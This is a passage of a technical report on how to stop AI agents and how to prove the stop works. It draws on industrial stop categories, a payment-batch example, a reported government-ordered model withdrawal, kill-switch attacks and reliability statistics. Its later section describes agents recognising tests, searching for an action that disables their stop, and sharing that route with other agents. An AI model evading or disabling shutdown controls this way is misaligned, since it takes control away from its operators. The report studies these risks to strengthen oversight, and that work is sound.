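A developer can reasonably promise to stop the copies on its own machines, provided that it keeps a complete inventory of them and has tested stopping them. It can promise the same for copies on a cloud provider's or customer's machines only if that organisation has agreed to stop them on the developer's order and has shown that it can. Where several organisations have to act, the developer can't promise to stop every copy faster than the slowest of them can respond.

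A developer cannot honestly promise to shut down a stolen copy of its model that it can't locate, but it can offer evidence about how it guards against theft, such as who can read the weights, how fast data can leave the servers that hold them, and how soon staff would notice a theft. A government order to turn off the model would not give the developer any more control over the missing copy.

When a developer openly releases a model's weights, a shutdown test covers only the service that the developer runs. The developer can't reverse the release if the model later proves dangerous, so any tests of whether it can replicate or resist being stopped need to come before the release.

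## Stopping without causing new harm

An operator who can stop every copy of an agent still has to decide how abruptly to stop them. Killing the process immediately prevents further action but can leave work half done. A gentler stop leaves things in better order but gives a harmful agent more time to act. Engineers have faced this choice for decades in factories, chemical plants and railways, and much of what they learned applies to agents.

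Stopping an AI system can also hurt people who depend on it. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, customers' automated work stopped mid-task, even though neither model resisted.

### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* lists them for the company's robots. The last column of this table applies them to agents, which the standard does not cover:

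| Category | What happens to a machine | The equivalent for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It loses power immediately | The operator kills the harness and everything it launched, without warning |
| 1 | It comes to a controlled stop, then loses power | The harness completes or undoes the current step and saves its records, then the operator kills it and revokes its credentials |
| 2 | It comes to a controlled stop and keeps its power | The harness stops acting, but the process, its memory and its credentials remain |

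A Category 2 stop, which leaves the machine powered, is not acceptable for an emergency shutdown, according to wenglor's *Stop Category*. The machine can start moving again, and a paused agent can likewise resume if someone makes a mistake or another program restarts it.

A pause is still useful when an alarm is uncertain, because staff can easily undo it. With an agent, unlike a motor, an operator can both freeze the process and suspend its credentials. This keeps the agent's memory for investigators and leaves the agent with little access if something resumes the process.

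The European Union's machinery regulation requires a way to isolate a machine from all its energy sources, but lets some circuits stay on, for example to hold parts in place or protect information. Likewise, an operator who shuts down an agent should normally leave the logs and databases running.

Engineers choose the stop category by assessing the machine's risks, according to the motor and drive maker Kollmorgen. A stop must override a start, and category 0, the immediate stop, must take priority. For an agent, this means a supervisor program must not restart the process during a stop, and an engineer must be able to turn a controlled stop into an immediate one. A controlled stop also needs a deadline enforced from outside the agent, or the agent could delay its shutdown by never finishing the current step.

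### Halfway through a batch of payments

Suppose an agent is paying 200 supplier invoices when an engineer discovers that someone has altered the file of bank details it uses. At that moment, the payments are in four different states:

| Payments | State | What can still go wrong | What staff can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | Completed | The money may have gone to the wrong people | Ask the bank or the recipients to return it |
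| 15 | Accepted by the bank but not completed | They may go through after the agent stops | Ask the bank to cancel them |
| 1 | Sent, with no reply yet | Nobody knows whether the bank received it | Check with the bank before sending it again |
| 104 | Waiting in the company's queue | Another program may send them | Hold the queue |

With a category 0 stop, the engineer kills the agent immediately. The agent sends nothing more, but one payment is still without a reply from the bank. If the agent records payments only after the bank confirms them, the company's records will show 95 payments when the bank may have received 96. An agent that resumed from those records could pay one supplier twice. The company can prevent this by giving each payment a unique reference and recording the payment before sending it, as long as the bank rejects repeated references.

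With a category 1 stop, the harness starts no new payments and waits a few seconds for the bank's reply. It marks the other 104 payments as held, saves a copy of the agent's memory, and exits. The engineer then revokes the bank credential. The "current step" should mean one payment, because if it meant the whole batch, the agent would send 104 more payments using the altered file. Even a 30-second grace period would allow 15 more if the agent sent one every two seconds.

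In a category 2 stop, the agent stays loaded, and the queue and bank credential stay ready for use. This would suit a minor query, such as whether one invoice was a duplicate, because the agent could resume within minutes. It is a poor choice here because the agent still has the altered details and the means to use them.

A category 1 stop with a short deadline is best for this batch if the engineer trusts the harness. If the agent might have changed the harness, the engineer should kill the agent at once, because leaving one payment uncertain is much better than letting 104 bad ones go through.

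Gulf News warns that after any of these stops, a dashboard showing no activity can make a problem look finished while connected services are still processing earlier instructions. Staff therefore need the bank's own records as well as the agent's.

Investigators will want the altered file, the agent's commands and reasoning, the bank's replies, and the time of the stop order. If the harness copies these to separate storage as the agent works, the copies will survive even a category 0 stop. Asking the agent to write a report before it shuts down is less reliable, because the agent may be the source of the problem.

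### Stopping in the right order

A safe state is one in which a stopped system and whatever depends on it do no further harm. For an escalator, that usually means standing still. A chemical reactor may hold hot material under pressure, so cutting its power can cause the explosion or leak the operator wanted to prevent.

Perez describes how process plants shut down safely. Engineers plan the order of a shutdown in advance and provide several layers of protection. Operators respond to alarms first. If a measurement crosses a set limit, an automatic system closes valves and brings the plant to its safe state. Relief valves and physical containment provide protection if the automatic system fails. In many plants, a loss of power or signal also drives the process towards the safe state.

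Engineers may also need to stop groups of agents in a particular order. Suppose one agent approves invoices, another pays them, and a third checks payments for fraud and can block them. If an engineer stops the fraud checker first, the paying agent can keep making payments without any checks. It would be safer to stop the paying agent first and keep the fraud checker running until pending payments are settled. The payment system should also refuse payments when the fraud checker does not respond, so that payments stop if the checker fails unexpectedly. Similarly, an agent that assigns tasks should stop before its helpers do, or it may give their unfinished work to new helpers.

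A shutdown can cause harm by removing something that was keeping a system safe, as happened in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, in 2013. A train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil was parked on a slope above the town, held by hand brakes and air brakes. When the lead locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, following railway instructions. This left no locomotive running to supply the air brakes. Their pressure leaked away, the train rolled into the town, and 47 people died.

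Before shutting down an agent, an operator needs to know what depends on it running. For example, a security agent might renew a temporary block on a stolen password every hour. If someone shut down the agent, the block would expire within the hour and the thief could get back in. The operator would first have to make the block permanent or have another program renew it.

Railways also have to coordinate stops, because a stationary train is a danger to the train behind it. Under the 1898 rule book, when a train stopped on the line, the guard had to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile, placing explosive charges to warn the next driver. Later, crews could clip a wire across the rails, which made the signalling system treat that stretch as occupied and automatically turn its signals to danger.

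Services that depend on an agent need a similar signal that it has stopped. Otherwise, they may keep sending it work, and the agent may carry out a backlog of outdated requests when it restarts.

People who order a stop also need to know that the order was received. At Holland Park station in London in 2013, passengers in a smoke-filled train pulled the alarm, saw little or no response and couldn't open the doors. About thirteen of them climbed out onto the track. An engineer who gets no response from a kill switch may also do something more drastic, such as shutting down a whole server. The switch should confirm immediately that it has received the order, and confirm separately when the agent has stopped.

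### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, went only to selected organisations. Two days later, Amazon gave US officials a report on a jailbreak, a way to bypass a model's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that officials spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to a source at Anthropic, the government then called at 1 p.m. Eastern Time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down.

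The written directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. Its ban on foreign nationals included those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

No account of the withdrawal suggests that either model resisted. Anthropic removed access itself, so the withdrawal did not depend on a model obeying an order. The four and a half hours between the directive and the loss of access are a poor measure of how quickly Anthropic can disable a model, because the company spent part of the day contesting the decision.

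Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and warns that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt new releases. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent legal process based on technical facts. It later reported that every other model it tested could reproduce the one attack demonstration in Amazon's report.

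A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access itself. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, thought the government's response didn't match the report, which Anthropic had shared with her. Outsiders can't easily settle the dispute because the government disclosed no specific finding.

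For customers, the withdrawal was like a category 0 stop. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that developers found automated work stopped mid-task and that companies rushed to switch to rival models. GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 across all its Copilot products but kept Anthropic's other models available. GitLab's agent chat service kept producing errors because it still offered Fable 5. GitLab's *Duo* (2026) records that users could select another model manually, and that engineers reduced the errors by removing Fable 5.

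Anthropic might have reduced the disruption by rejecting new tasks while letting running ones reach a safe stopping point. But the order took effect immediately, so letting foreign users finish their work could have violated it.

Anthropic could switch off two models and leave the others running because its systems already treated them separately. An operator can cut off access for a particular customer, country or task only if its records and controls separate access that way before the emergency.

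On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a limited group of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Fable 5 had been unavailable for 19 days, and at first it returned only on Anthropic's own services, with other companies' cloud platforms to follow.

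Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The company says it blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases, but also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding. Blocked requests go to an older model, Opus 4.8, so users still get an answer. This stop is much narrower than the original withdrawal because users lose Fable 5 only for certain requests.

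### Why operators hesitate

People often fail to stop a system even when the rules require it. Pilots are supposed to abandon a landing when their approach is unstable, but Perez cites a Flight Safety Foundation study that found they do so only about 3% of the time. An operator deciding whether to stop an AI agent faces similar pressure to continue, because stopping has immediate drawbacks and the harm it would prevent may never happen.

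Companies that depend on the agent bear much of that cost. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio says that a switch could itself cause economic harm if someone triggered it too aggressively or without clear standards. The damage can also outlast the stop. After the US government halted deepwater drilling in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, rigs left the area and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

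Narrower stops can be justified on weaker evidence. Suppose a fault would cost a company $1 million and a stop would prevent the entire loss. If halting the whole payment service costs $200,000, it is worthwhile only when the chance of a real fault exceeds 20%. If pausing one agent costs $2,000, it is worthwhile above 0.2%. The lower threshold assumes that the company has identified the right agent, which responders at OpenAI could not immediately do in July.

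Many companies may have no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. In a survey by the software company Kiteworks, 79% of 459 security and compliance professionals said their organisations had none. Kiteworks sells compliance software, so it has a reason to publicise the problem.

Sometimes an operator can remove one dangerous function and leave the rest running. When US regulators recalled about two million Teslas over their Autosteer feature in 2023, Tesla sent a software update that added alerts and restrictions, and all the cars stayed on the road. A company could similarly withdraw an agent's permission to make payments but let it keep reading invoices.

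Fallback systems also reduce the harm a shutdown can cause. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security advises companies to list the processes that use each AI model and prepare a fallback for the most important ones. The fallback could be another model, simpler software or staff who can do the work by hand. Smaller companies are likely to depend on the same few models, so a shutdown may hurt them more.

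A fallback can undo the stop, however. If the payment agent's harness automatically switched to another provider's model, the new model could read the same altered file and keep paying the wrong people. Letting another model take over unfinished work makes sense after an ordinary outage, but after a safety stop the company should keep the old tasks on hold and let the fallback handle new work only once staff have checked its inputs.

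### False activations and attacks on the switch

Anyone who can stop a system can also stop it without good reason. One British train operator recorded 219 malicious uses of emergency alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each. Railways discourage this with fines, but a fine is unlikely to deter an anonymous attacker who has broken into a company's network.

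An attacker could use an AI kill switch to disrupt a business or disable its defences. For example, a thief might shut down a fraud-checking agent just before sending false payments. The harness can check the signature on stop requests that a model would otherwise read and trust, but the accounts that control external stops also need protection.

Requiring two people to approve every stop would make such attacks harder but would also delay legitimate stops. A company could instead let any authorised engineer stop one agent or briefly pause all of them, and require a second person's approval to extend the full pause. An attacker with one stolen account could then pause all the agents only briefly each time, although repeated pauses would still be disruptive. The fraud checks should be exempt from the pause, or payments should stop when the checks do.

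The opposite kind of attack prevents the stop from working. In 2017, investigators found malicious software, later named Triton, in a petrochemical plant reported to be in Saudi Arabia. It could reprogram the controllers meant to bring the plant to a safe state in an emergency. Investigators discovered the software only because it had accidentally shut down the plant.

Triton was discovered because the controllers defaulted to a shutdown when something went wrong. An operator of AI agents could copy this by making each agent stop whenever it loses contact with the switch. This would make it harder for an attacker to disable the switch unnoticed, but easier to cause a needless stop, since breaking the connection would be enough. That tradeoff is good for an internal test, but an agent that helps run a hospital would need a reliable fallback.

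### Conditions for a restart

Aviation has strict rules for returning aircraft to service after a safety stop. In March 2019, after two fatal crashes, US regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX but let aircraft already in the air continue to their "soonest planned landing". They lifted the ban in November 2020, after changes to the software and pilot training, but each aircraft still needed the required corrections before it could fly again. In 2013, after two battery incidents, airlines had to modify the battery system of each Boeing 787 before flying it again.

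Both orders made the aircraft's return depend on whether the operator had removed the risk, not on a set date or the end of the accident investigation. OpenAI's restart of its cybersecurity tests on 7 July would not have met that standard.

For the payments agent, staff would first have to find out what happened to each of the 96 payments it had sent. They would also need to correct the bank details, learn how someone altered them, and check that the agent had left no scheduled tasks. Gulf News recommends agreeing in advance who can approve a restart, since technical staff may not know how an interruption affects the business. The finance team should therefore have a say as well as the engineers.

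Until then, nobody should be able to restart the agent by accident. EU machinery rules require a lockable power isolator if reconnecting a machine could endanger people. A company can do much the same for an agent by blocking its identity and letting only named staff remove the block.

Kollmorgen's guidance adds that resetting a stop must not create a hazard. Removing the block should therefore not automatically release the 104 payments still in the queue. Staff could first let the agent prepare ten of them, then check the bank details against a trusted copy and approve each payment by hand. Only then would they restore the agent's permission to pay on its own.

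## How much testing shows that a stop works

About 3,000 successful stops in a row would show, with 95% confidence, that a stop fails no more than once in 1,000 attempts. A company running one test every five minutes could finish in about ten days. US rules set the same standard for the systems that end a rocket's flight if it becomes dangerous, although launch companies mostly meet it by analysis. The calculation applies to failures that happen by chance, but a capable agent may look for a case in which the stop fails.

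### A claim that can be tested

A claim about a stop must be more specific than "our agent has a kill switch" to be testable. For the billing agent, the claim might be that within 60 seconds of an authorised engineer ordering a stop, every running copy and everything those copies launched will end and stay ended. It might also include a limit of 0.1% on the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that a protective control does not work when somebody uses it.

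Under this wording, a copy that stops after 70 seconds counts as a failure, and so does one that a supervisor program restarts an hour later. Time is measured from the order to stop, so the claim does not cover how long people take to notice trouble.

The acceptable failure probability depends on how often the company needs the stop. If monitors caught five dangerous runs a day, as in the earlier example about false alarms, one run would keep running after a stop about every 20 days at a 1% failure probability, and about every 200 days at 0.1%. A company that expects one emergency in several years could accept a higher probability, unless a single failure would be catastrophic.

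### Counting failure-free tests

A short run of successes may just be luck. *Is Parallel Programming Hard* (2017), a programming textbook, gives the example of a program that fails 10% of the time but will still pass five tests in a row 59% of the time.

If a stop fails with probability *p*, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The operator needs enough tests to bring that chance down to 5%:

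n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Rounding up gives these numbers:

| Highest acceptable failure probability | Failure-free tests for 95% confidence | Failure-free tests for 99% confidence | Time for 95%, at one test every five minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 459 | 25 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 | 10 days |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 | 104 days |

The 95% means that a stop with a failure probability above the limit would pass this many tests less than 5% of the time, not that the stop has a 95% chance of meeting the limit.

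The same formula shows that a small test can prove little. Anthropic's Opus 5 obeyed all 50 plain stop orders in *ShutdownMod*'s smaller test, but a model that disobeys almost 6% of the time would have a 5% chance of doing as well. In the Nexus experiment, replacing a device's credential stopped all six queued commands, but a method that fails 39% of the time would also have about a 5% chance of stopping all six.

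If one test fails, the number of tests needed to support the 1% limit rises from 299 to 473. The company should decide before testing starts whether it will allow a failure and run the extra tests. Otherwise it could keep adding tests until the results looked good. In practice, engineers will usually fix the fault, and the count then has to start again because the stop has changed.

The tests can also help set the deadline. If a company times 299 stops, it can be 95% confident that no more than 1% of future stops will take longer than the slowest of those. The average time would be much less useful, because the danger comes from the slow stops.

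### Evidence from before the tests

Engineers may have other reasons to trust a stop, such as a careful review of its code. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) examines a way to combine such confidence with test results. It starts from this formula:

probability of failure on demand = chance that the software has a fault × chance that it fails if it has one

Suppose reviewers are 90% confident that a stop has no faults, and they assume that a faulty version would fail 1% of the time. The overall probability of failure is then 0.1%. If the stop passes 299 tests, the chance that it has such a fault drops from 10% to about 0.6%, and the probability of failure drops to about 0.006%.

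That is far better than the 1% limit that the tests alone would support, but it relies on the reviewers' judgment. If the fault caused only one failure in 10,000 stops, the same tests would lower the chance of a fault only from 10% to 9.7%. The method also works much better for a short program that kills a process than for a language model, because nobody can review a model's weights and say with 90% confidence that it will always obey.

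### Tests that are too much alike

The table assumes that the tests are independent and representative. Tests are representative if each situation comes up as often in them as in real use. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) calls this pattern of use an operational profile. If a third of real stops happen while the agent is running a database command, a third of the test stops should too.

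This can conflict with the usual aim of testing, which is to find faults quickly. Engineers often find them by overloading a system or cutting its connections. Such tests are valuable, but their failure rate is a poor guide to the rate in ordinary use.

Independence is a problem when many tests use the same task. *ShutdownMod* planned 3,000 tests for each model in each set of tasks, by giving 50 tasks 60 variations each. If a model obeys in one version of a task, it will probably obey in the others, so the later versions add less evidence. Survey researchers use this formula to adjust for similar answers:

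effective number of tests = total tests ÷ (1 + (tests per task − 1) × correlation)

If the correlation were 0.1, for example, the 3,000 tests would be worth about 435 independent ones. Passing all of them would then support an upper limit of about 0.7% on the failure rate, rather than 0.1%. The same number of tests would provide better evidence if they covered more tasks with fewer variations of each.

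*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) gives a theorem for checking how much confidence should fall when assessors doubt that the tests are independent. Even with independent tests, the paper's example requires between 10,000 and 100,000 of them to reach 99% confidence.

Real stops can supply some of this evidence. A company that pauses 100 runs a day because of false alarms would collect 2,995 results in a month, under real conditions and at no extra cost. It would have to record every attempt and check each time that everything had stopped.

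### Stopping 1,200 copies

A stop that is reliable for one copy can be unreliable for a large group. If each of 1,200 copies has an independent 0.1% chance of failing to stop, as in the earlier example, all of them stop only about 30% of the time.

For a company to have a 95% chance of stopping all 1,200 copies of an agent, each copy could fail to stop only about once in 23,000 attempts. Showing this by testing single copies would take about 70,000 tests without a failure. The company could instead start 1,200 copies, stop them together, and repeat this 59 times without a failure, which involves about the same number of individual stops.

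The group tests are better evidence because they don't assume that the copies fail independently. A gateway that blocks one agent instantly might fall behind when it has to block 1,200, and no number of single-copy tests would show that. Running 1,200 copies 59 times would be expensive, though, so many companies will have to settle for weaker evidence or run smaller groups.

### Faults that stay hidden between tests

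Passing 2,995 tests in ten days shows that the stop works now. Six months later, a changed password or a moved server could break it, and nobody would notice until they needed it. Regular tests limit how long such a fault can stay hidden.

If hidden faults appear at a steady rate and every test finds them, then:

average failure probability = failure rate × time between tests ÷ 2

The formula divides by two because a fault appears, on average, halfway between two tests. With one hidden fault every ten years, yearly tests give an average failure probability of 5% (0.1 × 1 ÷ 2). Monthly tests reduce it to about 0.4%, and weekly tests to about 0.1%.

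One fault in ten years may be optimistic for an agent's stop, which depends on accounts, permissions and network addresses that change often. If something broke the stop four times a year, its average failure probability would be about 17% with monthly tests and about 0.5% with daily tests. Daily testing is practical only if software does most of it.

Frequent tests usually leave something out. A daily test might stop a spare copy of the agent but not revoke the real database password, because revoking it would interrupt the company's work. *Probability of Failure of Safety-Critical Systems Subject to Partial Tests* (2010) models this by dividing faults into those a partial test can find and those it can't. Each partial test resets the risk from the first group, while the risk from the second keeps growing.

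Suppose a monthly test finds 80% of the faults that appear once in ten years, and a complete test each year finds the rest:

average failure probability = (0.8 × 0.1 × 1/12 ÷ 2) + (0.2 × 0.1 × 1 ÷ 2) ≈ 1.3%

This is about three times the figure for complete monthly tests, and most of it comes from faults that the monthly test misses. Without the yearly test, the chance of such a fault being present would reach about 10% after five years, however good the monthly results were.

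### Controls that fail together

A common cause of failure can undo most of the reliability gained by adding a second stop. In the earlier example of two stops that relied on one identity service, the service caused only about a tenth of each stop's failures, yet it raised the chance that both would fail from 0.01% to about 0.11%. Almost all of the joint failures came from the service, so adding a third stop that used the same service would hardly help.

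Shared causes also make it risky to test controls separately. *Optimising the reliability that can be claimed for a software-based system* (2022) notes that engineers sometimes cannot test a whole system because its parts are not all available at once. It describes a general method for calculating a cautious limit from independent tests of the parts. When the parts play identical roles, dividing the tests evenly between them gives the best result.

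If two controls fail independently, 299 failure-free tests of each would support an upper limit of 0.0025% on the chance that both fail. Testing them as a pair would take about 120,000 tests to support the same limit. But if a tenth of the failures were shared, the chance that both fail could be about 20 times higher, and the separate tests would not reveal it. A company that relies on separate tests therefore needs to examine how the controls are built for evidence that they are independent.

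### Rockets

A flight safety system tracks a rocket and ends its flight if the rocket becomes dangerous. It is a close precedent for an AI stop because both must act quickly on something already out of control.

Section 450.145 of the US launch rules requires the equipment on the rocket and the equipment on the ground to each have a design reliability of 0.999 at 95% confidence. If both have to work, and each only just meets the requirement, the whole system works about 99.8% of the time.

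The strict requirement applies when a foreseeable failure would cause, on average, more than 0.01 casualties outside the areas the operator controls. For failures that would cause between 0.001 and 0.01, the *FAA's Agency Advisory Circular* (2025), a draft from the US aviation regulator, sets a reliability of 0.900 at 95% confidence. Tests alone could show this with 29 successes, compared with 2,995 for the strict requirement. The FAA (2026) now licenses all commercial launches under these rules, known as Part 450.

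An earlier rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) called 0.999 a "predicted reliability", which the operator had to demonstrate by analysis with a statistically valid model rather than by destroying 2,995 rockets. Under the draft circular, a company can meet the lower figure by following design requirements, testing components beyond the conditions they are expected to face, and checking the entire system before flight. The rocket figures are therefore not observed success rates, and a company that cited them as a precedent for its AI stop would need an equally detailed analysis.

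Some of the other requirements would transfer well to AI agents. The operator has to account for the delay between a rocket breaking a flight limit and the system activating, and calculate the danger to the public both when the system works and when it fails. The FAA's definition of reliability includes not ending a normal flight by mistake, so a system that activated at the slightest doubt would not count as reliable.

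The draft circular also says that if the equipment that ends the flight cannot survive the conditions in which it may be needed, the operator must treat its reliability as zero. By the same reasoning, a stop that an AI agent can switch off should be treated as having zero reliability, however many tests it has passed.

### Industrial plants and trading firms

Process plants use automatic protective systems, such as those that close valves when a reactor's pressure gets too high. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, grades protective functions into four integrity levels by how reliable they must be. The required failure probability depends on the hazard, as it does for rockets. According to *Optimising the reliability that can be claimed for a software-based system*, the standard recommends statistical testing, which directly estimates the probability of failure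 on demand.

Trading firms' kill functions look more like an AI kill switch, but the rules for them contain no reliability figure. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders immediately, on every trading venue. They must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader or client behind each order. OpenAI's responders lacked this kind of information on 19 July.

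The EU's markets regulator explains in *ESMA's Kill functionality* (2017) that firms can combine switches and procedures instead of using a single button or piece of software, as long as one decision can withdraw all the orders, or any subset of them, at once. This is a sensible model for agents whose parts run at several companies.

The EU rules require a firm to check once a year that its kill function and other controls can withstand twice the highest message volume and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. The test must not affect live trading. For an operator that has run 1,200 agents at once, the equivalent test would use 2,400.

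Yearly tests are useful for finding hidden faults and overload problems, but they can't show that a stop rarely fails. A firm would need 299 years of successful tests to support the claim that its stop fails at most 1% of the time.

Firms also vary in how thoroughly they test. The *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) by the FCA, the UK's financial regulator, examined ten firms and found that most kept complete inventories of their algorithms, but some firms' simulations did not appear to cover a wide range of market conditions. ESMA (2026) reports that national supervisors in the EU have taken different approaches to testing.

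The SEC, the US securities regulator, requires brokers with market access to review the effectiveness of their controls at least once a year, and their chief executives to certify that the controls comply. *FINRA's Market Access Rule*, guidance from the body that oversees US brokers, reports that some firms failed to document the review, for example by not keeping a list of the controls they had checked. The certificate is weak evidence if the firm has no record of what it tested.

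The failure of Knight Capital shows how much money a stop can save in trading. On 1 August 2012 the firm's software placed millions of unintended trades within 45 minutes, according to the *Los Angeles Times* article "Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine" (2013). Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. The SEC found that an internal system had sent staff 97 emails pointing to the error before the market opened, and that nobody acted on them that day.

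A function that only cancels unexecuted orders would not have reversed the trades already made. The algorithm could also have kept sending new orders unless the firm switched it off. An AI stop can pass its test and still leave the same gaps if the test checks only the part the rule mentions.

| System | Reliability required | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Rocket flight safety system, higher risk | 0.999 at 95% confidence, for each part | Analysis, backed by tests |
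| Rocket flight safety system, lower risk (draft guidance) | 0.900 at 95% confidence | Design rules, component tests and checks before flight |
| Industrial protective system | Depends on the integrity level | Includes statistical testing, which IEC 61508 recommends |
| EU trading firm's kill function | None stated; cancellation must be immediate | Yearly review and stress test |

### When the system looks for the gap

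These precedents, such as rocket flight safety systems and plant valves, concern equipment that fails by accident. AI agents may be able to study the systems meant to stop them and tell other agents how to avoid being stopped. Differences like these weaken each assumption behind the calculations.

Models and harnesses change often. If a company releases a new version every week, a ten-day series of tests will outlast the version it started with. Running the tests in parallel would save time. The EU trading rules require further testing after a substantial change, but for an agent even a provider's unannounced update might be substantial. The problem is smaller for an external stop that the agent can't influence, because a test of whether the cloud operator can shut down a server should remain valid when the model changes.

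Representative tests are also hard to design. A model may recognise a test and behave differently, and emergencies are rarer and stranger than the routine stops that make up most test programmes. Suppose 99% of stops are routine and fail 0.01% of the time, while the other 1% are emergencies in which the agent has interfered with its controls, and these fail half the time. The overall failure probability is then about 0.5%, nearly all of it from the emergencies. A programme that tested only routine stops would find a failure rate about 50 times lower.

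Even tests on a perfectly representative set of past emergencies would not be enough to show that a stop will work, because a capable agent can change its behavior in response to the controls. A failure probability averages over many situations, but an agent that wants to keep running needs only one in which the stop fails.

Suppose one in 10,000 of the actions available to a group of agents would disable the stop. If the agents chose actions at random, they would have about an 83% chance of finding such an action in 17,600 attempts, the number Hugging Face recovered from the July attack (1 − 0.9999¹⁷⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.83). Capable agents choose better than random. Once one agent had found the action, it could tell the others, as the agents in July shared what they learned on their message board, and a stop that had failed once in 10,000 tests could then fail every time.

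The calculations make sense for accidental faults in controls that the agent cannot reach, such as a gateway that falls behind or a password that has expired. For these faults, 2,995 failure-free tests mean roughly what they would mean in a factory. A control that the agent can reach should count for nothing, just as rocket equipment does if it can't survive the flight.

Random trials are a poor way to answer the separate question of whether the agent can reach a control. People or other agents have to attack the control deliberately, as OpenAI's teams of agents did before training resumed in October. The results of such an attack can't be converted into a probability of failure, because nobody knows how the routes the attackers tried compare with those a more capable agent would find.

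## What a test programme would contain and what the law asks for

A company that depends on an AI agent can find out whether it could stop that agent only by testing its staff, records and recovery plans as well as the switch. Few laws require any of this. Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding requirements about stopping AI systems in only seven. The most detailed bill in the US Congress would require large developers to maintain a kill switch, but not to test it.

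Other dangerous industries present evidence of this kind in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a defensible, structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed safety cases for its most advanced training runs. A company could also make a safety case that it can stop an agent in everyday use.

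### Seven tests for one agent

Seven tests would check the billing company's claim that it can stop every copy of its agent within 60 seconds of an order, and the steps before and after the stop. The pass conditions here are suggestions, not figures from a standard, and the company should set its own before testing starts.

| Test | Procedure | Measurement | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Compare the company's list of copies, credentials and scheduled jobs with outside records; hide 20 harmless items for staff to find | Items missing from the list; hidden items found | Nothing is missing, and staff find all 20 within an hour |
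| Stop requests | Send a genuine order during each of 299 varied tasks, and plant a false one in each of 299 others | Genuine orders that fail; false orders that work | No genuine order fails and no false one works |
| External stop | Replace the model with a script that ignores every order, then use the real stop | Time until the last process ends and the last credential fails | Under 60 seconds in all of 2,995 runs |
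| Isolation | Give attackers control of one layer at a time and let them try to reach an outside server | Messages that arrive; time until an alarm | No message arrives, whichever layer the attackers control |
| Restart and leftover access | After a stop, try every old credential and wait longer than any schedule, queue or token lasts | Processes that return; credentials that still work | None |
| Stop drill | Cause a realistic alarm without warning the staff on duty | Time to the alert, the order, the stop and the confirmation | Alert within 30 minutes, order within another 30, stop within 60 seconds |
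| Recovery | Stop the agent halfway through a job, keep the service going without it, then restart it | Records lost, repeated or in doubt; time to restore a minimum service | Staff account for every record, and nobody can restart the agent without approval |

The company can run most of these tests on a copy of the system with copied data. The stop drill is the main exception, because it has to involve the live system and the people who look after it.

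### Finding the copies

The inventory test comes first because staff can't stop a copy of the agent they don't know about. The testers ask the cloud operator which machines are running and the model provider which accounts are making calls, and they check the login service for valid tokens. Anything they find that is missing from the company's own list counts as a failure.

Something might be missing from all the records, so the testers also hide 20 items for staff to find. One might be a second harness that runs for a minute each night, and another an old database key that nobody uses. The hidden items should show little activity, since the copy that OpenAI overlooked in July was a checkpoint with little traffic. If staff find all 20, the company can be 95% confident that they miss no more than about 14% of such items.

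The list should also cover what the agent has produced. OpenAI's September guidelines recommend that developers be able to identify every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating training data or grading other models, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. For the billing agent, the list would include any scripts it wrote that other teams now run.

### Obedient and disobedient agents

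Testers make the stop requests in the words staff actually use, during the kinds of work the agent normally does. They judge the result by what happens on the server. An agent that reports it has stopped while its script keeps deleting records fails the test, and so does an agent that returns an empty reply.

A few failures here need not disqualify the agent, because the company's claim depends on the external stop. But if a request has not worked within, say, ten seconds, the harness should then treat it as a refusal and kill the agent automatically. The testers would also need to check that it does.

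Testers can run the external-stop test without a disobedient model by replacing the model's replies with a script that ignores every order, starts background programs, hands work to helpers and renews its token just before the stop. This takes few enough resources to repeat thousands of times, and it makes the test harder than one that relies on a real model misbehaving.

Some runs should take place while something else is broken. The testers could switch off the company's identity service and check that the emergency account still works, or start ten times the usual number of copies. They should record the slowest stop as well as the average. Perez notes a similar measure in Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard. Microsoft asks developers to describe how long a rollback, or turning off a feature, takes to reach every endpoint.

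### Checking a 35-second claim
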